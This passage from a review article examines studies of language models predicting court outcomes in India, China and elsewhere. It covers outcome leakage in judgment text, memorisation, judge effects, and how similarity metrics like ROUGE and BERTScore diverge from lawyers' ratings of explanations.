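GPT-3.5 Turbo matched lawyers if they would be right 70% of the time given only the facts, but was well behind if they would be right 85% of the time. We can't tell from the Indian data which is true. The UK tribunal study is better evidence, because its two doctoral candidates read the same summaries as GPT-3.5 and clearly beat it. So the 2024 conclusion was probably right about GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the 2024 experiment doesn't establish it.

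### A bigger dataset and a retrained Llama-2

*NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama*, also from Nigam's group, tried to improve both kinds of model with more Indian data. Its dataset has 702,945 cases from the Supreme Court, the High Courts, tribunals and district courts, about twenty times as many as the 2021 collection. Some of the test cases were decided between January 2020 and April 2024, which makes them a useful check on memorisation, because InLegalBERT's original training text came almost entirely from cases up to 2019.

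| Cases from 2020 to 2024 | Number | Always giving the commoner outcome | InLegalBERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 1,812 | 67.8% | 87.2% |
| High Courts | 29,216 | 53.2% | 89.5% |
| Tribunals | 19,034 | 52.6% | 82.8% |
| Daily orders and district courts | 17,002 | 62.4% | 89.6% |

These are the highest accuracies any of the Indian studies reports for a fine-tuned model, and they don't fall on the newer cases. The High Court result is the most impressive because the two outcomes there are almost equally common. But the models' input includes the courts' reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the models can forecast decisions.

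The same InLegalBERT scored only 72% on the older test set of Malik and colleagues. When the researchers looked into the drop, they found that cleaning had left some case results in the older data. A search-and-replace had also turned "co." into "company" and "no." into "number" even inside other words, producing errors such as "companysider" for "consider". These faults also affect the other studies that use those cases, including the 2024 input experiment.

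INLegalLlama is a version of Llama-2-7B with two further rounds of training. The first used the plain text of 38,321 Supreme Court cases and 100,000 High Court cases to teach it Indian law. The second used the PredEx cases with their outcomes and explanations. On the PredEx test, it scored 76.1% when it gave both an outcome and an explanation, well above the 50% to 57% of ordinary Llama-2 and two points below RoBERTa. When it gave only the outcome, it scored 52.0%.

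That 24-point difference is strange. Neither round of training helped much without the other, and the researchers attribute the gain to combining prediction with explanation, which they compare to chain-of-thought reasoning. But writing an explanation can improve a verdict only if the model writes it before the verdict, and the prompt format they took from Vats and colleagues seems to put the verdict first. Training on the explanations may have taught the model which passages of a judgment matter, but the paper doesn't test this.

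Memorisation may also have helped. The number 38,321 is exactly the sum of the training, validation and test cases in the paper's three-outcome Supreme Court data, so the model's first round of training probably included all of them. PredEx came from the same website, and some of its test judgments were very likely among them. However, the model that gave only outcomes was trained on the same cases and did not benefit. Another team would need to repeat the experiment with the PredEx test cases excluded from that training before the 76% could count as a general result about retraining.

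### Newer models on Indian cases

In 2026, *Vichara* reported that GPT-4o mini beat RoBERTa on PredEx, with a macro-F1 of 81.5 out of 100 against 78.3. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.7. On the annotators' 56 cases, GPT-4o mini scored 80.3 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.5. Neither of these two models had any extra training. The paper's software breaks the judgment into separate decisions, keeps those made by the court hearing the appeal, and asks the model whether they favour the appellant, so the task is closer to reading the ruling than predicting it.

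Stronger models have mostly been tested on Indian law in tasks other than predicting judgments. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, gave frontier models India's public law examinations. The models regularly cleared the historical pass marks and often matched the best recent candidates on multiple-choice papers. No model beat the top human candidate on the long written answers for the Supreme Court's own qualifying exam, which lawyers graded blind. Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROSLEX*, tested versions of DeepSeek, Llama, Claude and GPT-4 on whether any of seven criminal provisions applied to a set of facts. Knowing the law and identifying the right provision are both useful for predicting an appeal, but neither study tested whether models could predict the outcome.

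### Saudi Arabia and China

Studies of other legal systems test newer models and define prediction differently. In *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025) gave small Llama models the facts and the court's reasons from Saudi commercial cases and had them write the final ruling. Training on 3,752 cases made the rulings much more like the real ones, as measured by similarity of wording and by marks out of 10 from another copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The study did not count how often the models ruled for the right party, so the question in its title remains open.

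Chinese criminal cases have a clearer target, because the model must name the law articles, the charge and the prison term. In *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with TOPJUDGE, a small neural network designed in 2018, which they trained on 94,494 cases. On 7,050 test cases, TOPJUDGE named the right articles 77% of the time and the right charge 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 44% for GPT-4o. Both predicted the right band of prison terms 37% of the time.

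The researchers then built a system around GPT-4o in which copies of the model play judges, an assistant, the defendant and counsel, and can look up statutes, definitions of charges and past cases. This system reached 87% on articles and 88% on charges, well above TOPJUDGE. Without these sources, its scores fell to 65% and 80%. The full system reached only 41% on prison terms, for which no text gives the answer.

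Results from India match this. Vats and colleagues' model did well at naming statutes when it had their text, but Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing from statutes and precedents when predicting the winner from the facts. Access to legal texts seems to replace training on labelled cases when the task is to find the right rule. It has helped much less with tasks that depend on how a judge will weigh a case.

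The strongest models in this group of studies appear in *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, November 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 3,462 real judgments from 2019 to 2024. Nine models wrote the reasoning and the ruling from the earlier parts of each document, including the court's findings of fact. The researchers then used another model to extract the outcome from each text and scored it by fixed rules.

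Civil and administrative claims could be upheld, partly upheld or rejected. The score for a prison term is the similarity between the predicted term a and the actual term b, 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b), so a prediction of 24 months scores 0.67 if the court gave 36.

| Model | Civil claims (macro-F1) | Administrative claims (macro-F1) | Charge (F1) | Prison term (similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.974 | 0.786 |
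| GPT-5.4 | 0.800 | 0.826 | 0.973 | 0.748 |
| LegalOne (legal model) | 0.786 | 0.808 | 0.973 | 0.731 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.782 | 0.841 | 0.970 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.750 |
| Grok-4 | 0.760 | 0.825 | 0.977 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.741 | 0.829 | 0.972 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.685 | 0.744 | 0.960 | 0.602 |
| WisdomInterrogatory (legal model) | 0.626 | 0.685 | 0.468 | 0.604 |

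The results for claims are the most interesting because they include partial success. Fine-tuned models in India recognised only about a fifth of partly successful appeals. A macro-F1 above 0.8 over three outcomes is hard to reach without recognising a good share of partly successful claims. This suggests a better result than in India, even allowing for differences between the two legal systems and for what the findings of fact may reveal about the outcome.

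The charge scores are less informative than they look. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.96 here, while GPT-4o got fewer than half the charges right in the test by Kang and colleagues. The most likely reason for the gap is that *ChJGBench* includes the background section of the judgment, which in a criminal case would normally record what the prosecutor had charged.

Legal specialization did not determine the ranking either. LegalOne, with 8 billion parameters, came third on civil claims, ahead of several far larger general models, while the other legal model came last in three of the four columns. All the models had difficulty choosing the right statutes in civil cases. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 0.595, and Llama scored 0.173.

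All the judgments come from a public website, and Hu, Kong and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some were in the models' training data. They tested no lawyers and no classifiers like InLegalBERT, so the benchmark only compares large language models with one another.

As of December 2026, studies have tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 on Chinese judgments, but none covers the stronger models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released since. For Indian appeals, the newest models with outcome scores are GPT-4o mini and open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

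## Whether the case text gives the answer away

Nearly all the Indian and Chinese scores come from testing models on text that a judge wrote after deciding the case, so the text may already contain the answer. "Prediction" covers three quite different tasks, and how much credit a right answer deserves depends on which one the model did.

### Three tasks with one name

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, attribute part of the confusion to vocabulary. In machine learning, predicting a label means assigning one, even if the event is long past, while lawyers use the word for future events. Medvedeva and other colleagues had already proposed a separate name for each task.

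Outcome identification means finding a result that the text states or implies. In the sugar case, the Supreme Court found that the bank had first claim on the money. A model that reads this finding only has to infer that the bank won.

Outcome-based judgement categorisation means sorting cases by result, using a text written after the decision that doesn't state the result. The passage about the pledge and the seizure of the sugar is such a text. The model needs to know something about which facts go with which results, but whoever wrote the passage already knew the result.

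Outcome forecasting uses only material that existed before the decision. For the sugar case, that would be the High Court's order and the bank's grounds of appeal.

Only forecasting helps a client who is still waiting for a ruling. As Medvedeva and McBride point out, a lawyer who wants to know how an old case ended can read the judgment. The Brazilian and US class action studies come close to forecasting. Their cases had already ended, but the people who wrote the lower court rulings and the complaints did not know the result.

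### What the 7% figure counts

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 English-language papers on legal judgment prediction, published between 2014 and August 2023, and found that only 12 (7.0%) actually predicted court decisions. They counted a paper if its own description of its data showed that the data had existed before the judgment. Seven of the twelve used text, and the others used coded variables about each case. Three more papers might have qualified, but their data were private. Including them would raise the share to about 9%.

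The 7% figure is the share of papers, 12 of 171, that qualified based on what went into the model. It isn't an accuracy rate, and it doesn't mean that the other 93% of the models failed. The abstract is easy to misread that way because it says that only this share are "doing what they set out to do". It also gives the number of papers loosely as "over 150", though the percentage is based on 171. A paper outside the twelve may report a sound classification experiment under the wrong name. Many of the papers also rely on the same few ready-made datasets. Chinese courts account for 78 of the 171, and the European Court of Human Rights for at least 27.

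The twelve papers report accuracies between 56% and 79%. Among the other papers, the survey cites scores of 98% for the European court and 99% for French courts. The scores come from different courts and tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much the later text helps.

Researchers could reply that a judgment is the fullest published account of a case. Malik and colleagues had argued similarly two years earlier to justify removing only the result. They wrote that bare facts are open to interpretation and that judges also weigh arguments, statutes, precedents and the ruling below. Judges do consider all of these, but a judgment also contains their conclusions about them, which nobody has in advance. Medvedeva and McBride don't object to training on judgments, provided the test uses text that was available before the ruling.

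Their harshest claim is that predicting outcomes from the text of judgments has no value for lawyers or clients. This seems right for a client with a pending case, because no judgment has been written yet. The scores can still show how well a model follows a judgment.

They also list the Indian corpus among the datasets that consist of facts taken from judgments. But it also contains the court's reasoning, so their objection applies to it more strongly than they claimed.

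### The court's reasons at the end of the document

The first sign of leakage in the Indian corpus is that BERT did best with the last 512 tokens of each judgment. Malik and colleagues then found the same pattern when they hid one chunk of a document at a time from their best model, the hierarchical XLNet, to measure how much its prediction depended on each chunk.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to its own predicted outcome when it reads everything, and p′ the probability it gives to that same outcome when chunk c is hidden. The score of the chunk is

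s(c) = p − p′

Suppose the model gives an appeal a 0.90 chance of success. If hiding the last chunk lowers that to 0.55, the last chunk scores 0.35. If hiding only the first chunk lowers it to 0.88, the first chunk scores 0.02. When the model predicts a dismissal, p is one minus its output, so a positive score always means the chunk supported the prediction.

Averaged over the test set, the chunks at the end had the highest masking scores. A version of the model with attention, which uses learned weights on the chunks, also gave those chunks the most weight. Malik and colleagues consider the masking result stronger evidence, because training directly adjusts attention weights but not masking scores. They take it to confirm that the rationale for a judgment comes near its end. Medvedeva and McBride would call the same finding a fault in the test, because no party to an appeal has that rationale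 in advance.

The instructions to the five annotators show that the documents still contain sentences that largely reveal the outcome. The annotators gave rank 1 to sentences leading immediately to the decision and rank 3 to sentences in which the court disagreed with the court or tribunal below. If the Supreme Court says the High Court was wrong, a reader can usually infer the decision.

The clues can also mislead. In one 1962 case, a sentence appears to say that the Supreme Court had accepted an appeal, but it refers to an earlier appeal in the same dispute. The later proceeding asked the court to review that result, and the court refused. Malik and colleagues cite the case as an example of a text that can confuse even legal experts.

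Leakage doesn't explain everything the models learned. Hierarchical XLNet, which read whole documents, scored eight points higher than the version that read only the ending, so the earlier parts also held useful information.

### Vichara: from the court's findings to the outcome

The six-stage software in *Vichara* relies on the court's own findings by design, although the paper's opening paragraph describes the field's aim as forecasting judicial outcomes.

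1. A classifier labels each sentence with one of seven roles, such as fact, argument, precedent, "ratio" or "ruling by present court".
2. A large language model reads the sentences labelled as facts and fills in a form with the parties, the main issue, what each side wants, and which court is hearing the appeal.
3. The model goes through the whole document in pieces of about 1,000 tokens and lists every "decision point". Each entry records an issue, who decided it, the outcome, and the reasoning and date if the text gives them. It also records whether the court hearing the appeal made the decision.
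4. The software discards the decision points of other courts. It passes the rest to the model with the last sentence labelled "ruling by present court", which the prompt describes as the most authoritative evidence of the court's position. The model then writes an account of the ruling, including which relief the court granted or refused.
5. The model compares this account with what the appellant wanted. It outputs 1 if the court granted any of it and 0 otherwise.
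6. The model writes an explanation for the outcome it has already chosen.

In stage 4 the prompt tells the model to leave out whether the appeal succeeded, but the account must still list the relief granted, so the instruction does little to hide the outcome.

The paper's worked example concerns a tax on the sale of standing timber. The Supreme Court had dismissed the state's appeal in 1969, and the state asked for a review because a retrospective amendment had changed the definition of goods. The last lines of the input say that the timber counted as goods, so its sale was a "sale of goods". Since the state wanted to tax the sale, this comes very close to stating the result. Despite the instruction, GPT-4o mini's account of the ruling ends with the court "granting the State's appeal", and the software then predicts that the state will succeed. GPT-4o mini also mistakenly listed the 1969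 dismissal as a decision of "This Court", the name it had given to the court hearing the review. The filter in stage 4 can't easily separate two decisions by the same court.

On the PredEx test set, GPT-4o mini was right 81.6% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 76.9%, Qwen2.5-7B 71.7% and Mistral-7B 69.4%. Half of these appeals succeeded, so all four models did far better than chance. The paper gives no score for GPT-4o mini when given the same judgments with one plain prompt, so we can't tell how much of the 81.6% comes from the six stages and how much from the text.

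The paper also reports what happened when the researchers removed one stage at a time. They did this with GPT-4o mini on the 56 cases that the five annotators had read:

| Version | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 80.4% | 80.3 |
| Without sentence roles (and so without the final labelled sentence) | 79.1% | 78.9 |
| Without the form describing the case | 77.8% | 77.4 |
| Without the account of the court's ruling | 73.2% | 72.9 |
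| Without decision points | 71.7% | 70.9 |

(For the full system, the paper's own version of this table prints a macro-F1 of 81.25. That is the macro-precision from its main results, where the F1 is 80.30.)

Dropping the final sentence and the other role labels lowered the score by about one point, less than one case out of 56. Dropping the decision points lowered it by almost nine points, or about five cases, even though the model could still read the whole judgment and its last labelled sentence. So no single closing sentence gives the answer away. Most of the benefit came from collecting the court's findings on each issue and separating them from those of the lower courts.

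These figures need some caution. The paper reports each as an average over five runs. Five runs on 56 cases make 280 predictions, so the average accuracy should be a multiple of 1/280. The unrounded figures, 79.12% and 71.65%, are not. Either some runs skipped cases or the numbers contain errors. The order of the versions may still be right.

Every version in the table had access to the court's reasoning. The paper doesn't include a version without that reasoning, which would have measured leakage.

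*Vichara* allows a fair comparison with lawyers on one narrow skill, working out a result from a court's own reasoning. The five annotators read the same 56 judgments, reasoning included, and each got between 50 and 55 right. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, got about 45.

### The judge's version of the facts

Giving a model only the facts of a case withholds the court's reasoning, and several Indian papers call this setup realistic. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* compares it to the position of a judge who must form a first view before hearing all the arguments.

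Medvedeva and McBride disagree, because the facts in a judgment are shaped by the case itself. Each side revises its account to answer the other's, and witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. Where the parties disagree, the court decides whom to believe, then records the facts that matter under the legal rules it has chosen to apply. The survey quotes Tippett and colleagues, who describe judgments as "highly selective summaries of the original case record", which the decision-makers write to be consistent with the decision.

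In the sugar case, the facts include that the revenue authority took the sugar by force from the bank's custody. A judge who thought the growers had first claim might have written more about the cane they hadn't been paid for.

The best evidence that the case text can give the answer away comes from a study of European Court of Human Rights cases. Medvedeva and colleagues trained the same model, a hierarchical BERT, on either the facts section of the final judgments or the statements of facts that the court publishes soon after receiving an application. Its F1 score was 0.92 with the final judgments and 0.64 with the earlier statements.

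The court draws up the early statement from the applicant's submission, so it gives mostly one side's account. The drop from 0.92 to 0.64 therefore likely reflects both missing information, such as the government's answer, and the loss of hindsight. How much each contributes doesn't matter to a user, who has neither the answer nor hindsight when the application comes in.

Facts from Indian judgments seem to reveal much less about the outcome, since XLNet beat the base rate by only about eight points on the passages that law students had marked. *TathyaNyaya* also tested the effect of wording by having Llama-3-70B rewrite the facts in simpler language. Accuracy should have fallen if the judges' phrasing had been hinting at the result, but it rose slightly, from 61% to 62% for XLNet and from 59% to 62% for InLegalBERT. Paraphrasing doesn't change which facts the judge chose to include, so this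 test can detect hindsight in the wording but not in the choice of facts.

XLNet's 81% on facts that a website had extracted automatically is much harder to believe. The paper's results show where the score appears:

| XLNet's training data | Accuracy on facts marked by law students | Accuracy on facts from the website |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by law students, 8,216 cases | 60.6% | 59.2% |
| Marked by law students, 13,629 cases | 59.1% | 61.2% |
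| From the website, 3,828 cases | 57.6% | 68.5% |
| From the website, 8,993 cases | 58.4% | 80.6% |
| Always giving the commoner outcome | 52.3% | 60.6% |

The high scores occur only when the training and test texts both come from the website. A model that had learned how facts lead to results should have kept some of its advantage on the students' passages, but this one lost all of it. One possible reason is that the website's tool regularly labels some reasoning as "facts", and XLNet learned to use it. Another is that the larger training set, which added cases with several petitions, overlaps with the test set. The paper doesn't discuss either possibility. Adding more of the students' cases didn't produce a similar jump, so the size of the training set alone is a poor explanation.

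Leakage can also come from inputs other than the case text. Medvedeva and McBride describe a decision tree for fair-trial cases at the European court that asks the user to settle a series of legal questions and then works out the result. Only a judge can settle those questions with authority, so the user is supplying part of the answer. They raise a similar doubt about a model for construction disputes that uses the value of the claim. A forecaster could know that value beforehand if it is the sum the claimant first asked for, but not if it is the sum established during the proceedings.

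### Statutes and precedents that the court chose

Judges decide on law as well as facts, so some researchers add relevant statutes and precedents to the input. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* took these from the judgments themselves. In *NyayaRAG*, Nigam and colleagues kept only the statutes each judgment cites, to make sure they were relevant.

Choosing the relevant law is a large part of deciding a case, though. Both sides in an appeal cite provisions and earlier rulings, and the judgment includes the ones the court found worth discussing. The sugar judgment relies on the contract statute's sections on pledges. Someone who knows that the court decided the case on the law of pledges, and not on the state's duty to see the cane growers paid, can already guess that the bank won.

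Llama-3.1-8B did not benefit from this advantage in *NyayaRAG*, and its accuracy stayed near chance. The model may have been too small to connect a statute with an outcome.

The same model did better with the summaries that were supposed to include the decision. In one of the printed examples, a dispute over a family's property, the model rejects the appeal partly because "the present court also dismissed the second appeals filed by the plaintiff". In India second appeals go to the High Court, so the model may have mixed up two courts. Either way, it used a decision it had found in the text to support its prediction. The score was still only 62%, perhaps because an 8-billion-parameter model reads summaries badly or because the summaries often left the decision out.

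*NyayaRAG* also uses a source of law that doesn't depend on what the court chose to cite. A search program finds the three most similar judgments in a collection of 56,387. A lawyer could do the same before a hearing, but only with judgments that already existed. The paper mentions no filter to exclude later judgments or the case itself. If the search did return any of these, they didn't visibly help, since adding the similar cases gave no consistent gain over the summaries alone.

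### Cases the model may have read before

A large language model's training data may also contain the answer. The judgments in the Indian corpus run from 1947 to April 2020, and Malik and colleagues collected them from the Indian Kanoon website, where anyone can read them. The training data of a model trained on large amounts of web text may well include some of these judgments in full, with the result. If the model has memorised one, it can give the right outcome without any legal reasoning. Memorisation differs from leakage because the answer is in the model instead of the input, so removing the court's reasons from the input does not prevent it.

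Malik and colleagues deleted the opening lines with the case number and dates, and anonymised the judges and parties. They did this to prevent bias, but it also makes a case harder, though not impossible, to recognise. The timber judgment in *Vichara*, for example, still contains the number of the earlier appeal and the exact date of its dismissal, which identify the dispute about as well as its name would.

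The low scores of the smaller models are some evidence against memorisation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% on the facts, and it would have scored higher if it had remembered many of these results. This is less reassuring about GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, because they scored much higher and larger models generally memorise more of their training text. *Vichara*, *NyayaRAG* and *TathyaNyaya* all have a section on limitations, but none of the three mentions memorisation.

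A model can't have memorized a judgment issued after its training ended, so testing it on later cases helps show how much of its score comes from memory. If it does as well on new cases as on old ones, memory probably explains little of its score, but if it does worse, either memory or a change in the mix of cases may be the reason. The corpus of Malik and colleagues has a test set with equal numbers of allowed and dismissed appeals, while two thirds of the Supreme Court cases from 2020 to 2024 in *NyayaAnumana* had the same outcome. The score for each period should therefore be compared with that period's own base rate. A set of later cases also goes out of date once newer models have trained on it.

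Testing on newer cases does not prevent leakage, and the texts in *NyayaAnumana* still contained the judges' reasoning. The only way to be certain of avoiding both leakage and memorized judgments is to record predictions while cases are pending and then wait for the courts to rule, as Medvedeva and McBride recommend.

Dates matter for fine-tuned models as well. Malik and colleagues split their corpus at random, so a model could train on judgments from 2015 and predict one from 1985. They wanted a system that finds features common to judgments from every period, and argue that one that only works on current law would be obsolete by the time anyone used it. That is a good reason to test on many periods, but not to train on judgments later than the test case. Later judgments discuss earlier ones and often report how they ended, so a random split can put the result of a test case into the training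 data. The Brazilian researchers avoided this by testing only on appeals that came after the training period.

### Knowing the judge

Some information that can give the answer away is legitimate to use because the parties have it too. The main example is the judge's identity, which Malik and colleagues left out of their corpus.

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) tried to measure how much knowing the judge helps to predict a ruling. It uses 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts between 2007 and 2017 on where a child should live after the parents separate. Zambrano chose this field because French law leaves judges unusually free. The Civil Code lists things a judge may consider, such as earlier arrangements and the child's wishes, but doesn't rank them or favour any solution. The courts chose the mother in 67% of rulings, the father in 22% and shared residence in 10%.

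Zambrano used a large language model to turn each ruling into a list of features, from which conventional machine-learning programs predicted the result. One general model was trained on the rulings of many judges, and specialist models were each trained on the rulings of one judge. If judges apply the law uniformly, the general model should predict better, since it had 20 to 100 times more rulings to learn from. It reached an F1 score of 82.6%, while the specialists reached up to 92.9%. The specialists' advantage did not carry over to other judges' cases.

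This is good evidence that something differs from judge to judge, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 92.9% is the score of the best of a group of models, each trained on perhaps a few hundred rulings, and the best result from many small tests tends to look better than it is. A model can also score well on a judge who almost always chooses the mother by learning only that habit. The effect of the judge is also hard to separate from that of the court. The mother won 59% of the rulings in Bourges and 73% in Douai, so a specialist model may have learned the habits of a region, or the kind of family that comes before its court. Comparing judges within one court would be a cleaner test.

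Each child counts separately, so the rulings come from only about 10,300 cases. Siblings share parents, a judge and most of the evidence, so a sound test has to keep them on the same side of the train-test split. The features also come from the finished rulings, so the specialists may partly have learned how each judge writes up a decision.

Even a smaller effect would matter for comparing models with lawyers. An advocate who appears regularly before a court knows its judges, but the models tested on the Indian corpus and the five annotators all read anonymised documents.

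## Scoring explanations by formula

Explanations are harder to score than predictions because they can be partly right. Having lawyers read them is slow and expensive, so most studies first compute how similar the model's text is to a reference explanation, usually passages that lawyers or law students marked in the judgment. A computer can score thousands of explanations this way, but the scores often differ from lawyers' opinions of the same models.

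### What each formula counts

Researchers developed ROUGE to evaluate machine-written summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. Suppose the model's explanation has c words, the reference has r words, and m words match, with each word in the reference matching at most once. Precision is then m/c and recall is m/r, and the F1 formula simplifies to:

ROUGE-1 = 2m / (c + r)

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words, so it is high only when the two texts share whole phrases. ROUGE-L replaces m with the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

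BLEU and METEOR come from machine translation. BLEU averages precision over single words, word pairs and often longer sequences, and lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference. METEOR also counts synonyms and other forms of the same word as matches, gives recall more weight than precision, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered.

BERTScore compares the meanings of an explanation and a reference text, as a language model represents them. The model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. BERTScore then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities over the explanation's words to get precision and over the reference's words to get recall.

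BLANC needs no reference explanation. It hides words in the source document and has a language model guess them with and without the explanation. The score is the increase in the share of correct guesses. It measures how much the explanation reveals about the document, not whether the explanation's reasons support the outcome.

### A wrong answer that scores 0.89

Suppose the reference is "The appeal is allowed because the notice was defective". One model writes the same sentence with "dismissed" in place of "allowed". Eight of its nine words match, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 8 / (9 + 9) = 0.89. The eight words are also in the same order, so its ROUGE-L is 0.89 too.

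Another model writes "Because service was bad the appellant wins". This is a fair paraphrase, but only three of its seven words, "because", "was" and "the", match the nine-word reference. Its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 3 / (7 + 9) = 0.38. Only two of those three words appear in the same order in both sentences, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 2 / (7 + 9) = 0.25.

| | "dismissed" for "allowed" | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
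| ROUGE-1 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| BLEU (words and pairs) | 0.82 | 0 |
| METEOR | 0.88 | 0.17 |

METEOR would give the paraphrase only about 0.36 even if its dictionary listed "bad" as a synonym of "defective", far below its score for the sentence with the wrong outcome. BERTScore should give the paraphrase a higher score. But "allowed" and "dismissed" appear in very similar sentences, so a language model probably represents them as similar, and the sentence with the wrong outcome would score well too.

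Longer texts make the problem worse. If a 300-word explanation copies the reference except for the one word that states the outcome, its ROUGE-1 score only falls from 1 to 0.997.

### Where the scores and the lawyers disagree

The clearest case is the PredEx study, in which Nigam and colleagues computed similarity scores for three models' explanations and had a senior legal expert rate a sample of 50 cases from 1 to 5.

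| Explanations on PredEx | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 3.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 2.84 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2.24 |

Instruction tuning doubled Llama-2's ROUGE-L, while the expert's mean rating of its explanations fell by 0.22. That fall could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.19. But if ROUGE-L measured what the expert cared about, doubling it should have visibly improved the rating.

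The Gemini Pro result is stronger evidence. Gemini Pro scored higher than the untuned Llama-2 on six of the seven similarity measures, all except ROUGE-1, but the expert rated it 0.82 points lower, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

The same team's results on the 54 cases from the annotators' set are harder to interpret because the paper's figures conflict. Instruction tuning raised ROUGE-L from 0.30 to 0.40. The paper's averages show the expert's mean rating falling from 3.65 to 3.30, but its counts of explanations receiving each mark give a mean of 3.30 before tuning and 3.65 after. One of the two sets of figures must have its rows swapped. The team praises the tuned model in the text, which fits the counts better. If the counts are right, ROUGE-L and the expert's ratings both rose with tuning on these cases.

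In *Vichara*, three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four models for clarity, usefulness and linking (how well the explanation connects the facts to the predicted outcome). The similarity scores below are for PredEx.

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.386 | 0.194 | 0.219 | 0.828 | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
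| Mistral-7B | 0.358 | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.829 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.387 | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.817 | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.321 | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.816 | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |

Qwen2.5-7B ranked first on six of the seven similarity scores on PredEx and on four of the seven on the annotators' cases. The advocates gave GPT-4o mini the highest marks on every criterion and gave Qwen2.5-7B the lowest for linking.

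Qwen's lead was often tiny, though. On ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L it scored 0.001 higher than GPT-4o mini, which is less than the variation between runs of the same model. The two models were effectively tied on these metrics, although the advocates rated them more than a point apart on a five-point scale.

BERTScore did better than the other formulas. On both datasets it ranked GPT-4o mini and Mistral-7B above the other two models, as the advocates did. This is mild evidence in its favour, since a random ranking of four models would have the same top two one time in six.

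The disagreement is even larger across papers. GPT-4o mini's ROUGE-L of 0.194 is lower than untuned Llama-2-7B's 0.211 on the same PredEx test set. The two groups of raters used different criteria, so their marks aren't directly comparable. Still, few lawyers would prefer Llama-2's explanations to GPT-4o mini's, which advocates rated between 4.4 and 5.

### One set of explanations, two BERTScores

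Vats and colleagues reported a BERTScore of 0.897 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations of the 54 cases. Nigam and a partly different team later reported 0.727 for the same model and cases, in a row labelled "reproduced". The gap of 0.17 is more than twice what instruction tuning added to Llama-2's score on PredEx.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 54 cases | Vats and colleagues | Nigam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
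| ROUGE-1 | 0.549 | 0.538 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.422 | 0.427 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.527 | 0.454 |
| BLEU | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| METEOR | 0.4685 | 0.4685 |
| BERTScore | 0.897 | 0.727 |
| BLANC | 0.3394 | 0.3394 |

The two teams' METEOR and BLANC scores match to four decimal places. New explanations from GPT-3.5 Turbo would almost certainly have changed both scores, so the second team very likely rescored the same texts with different software or settings.

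The most likely reason the BERTScores differ is that the papers used different language models to represent the words. The software offers many models, which produce scores on quite different scales, and neither paper's description of its metrics names the one it used. The software can also rescale scores so that unrelated texts get about 0, but rescaling alone doesn't explain the 0.727. With the default English model, unrelated sentences score about 0.83 before rescaling, so a score of 0.897 would become about 0.4.

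The first paper may also have used more than one BERTScore setting. Its score of 0.399 for explanations of which statutes apply is implausibly low for an unrescaled score from the default model. Vats and colleagues suggest that their legal expert's good marks for the judgment explanations, 7.2 out of 10 on average, may account for the high BERTScore. But the expert marked explanations for ten other cases, which had no reference explanations, so the paper doesn't show that the two measures agree on the same texts.

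The BERTScores in *Vichara* are between 0.816 and 0.829 for every model on both datasets. These are higher than any BERTScore in the PredEx paper, although *Vichara*'s ROUGE-L scores are less than half those of the instruction-tuned Llama-2. The two papers almost certainly used different settings, so their BERTScores can't be compared.

### How alike lawyers' own explanations are

A ROUGE-L of 0.44 is hard to interpret without a lawyer's score for comparison. Malik and colleagues had five annotators mark the decisive sentences in the same 56 judgments. ROUGE-L between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.61 to 0.87, which provides a ceiling for models.

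To produce the machine's explanations, the researchers ranked sentences by the hierarchical XLNet model's masking scores and kept about the top 40% from each chunk that had supported the prediction. These extracts had a ROUGE-L of 0.41 to 0.44 with the five lawyers' explanations. The highest of these scores was well below the lowest score between any two lawyers.

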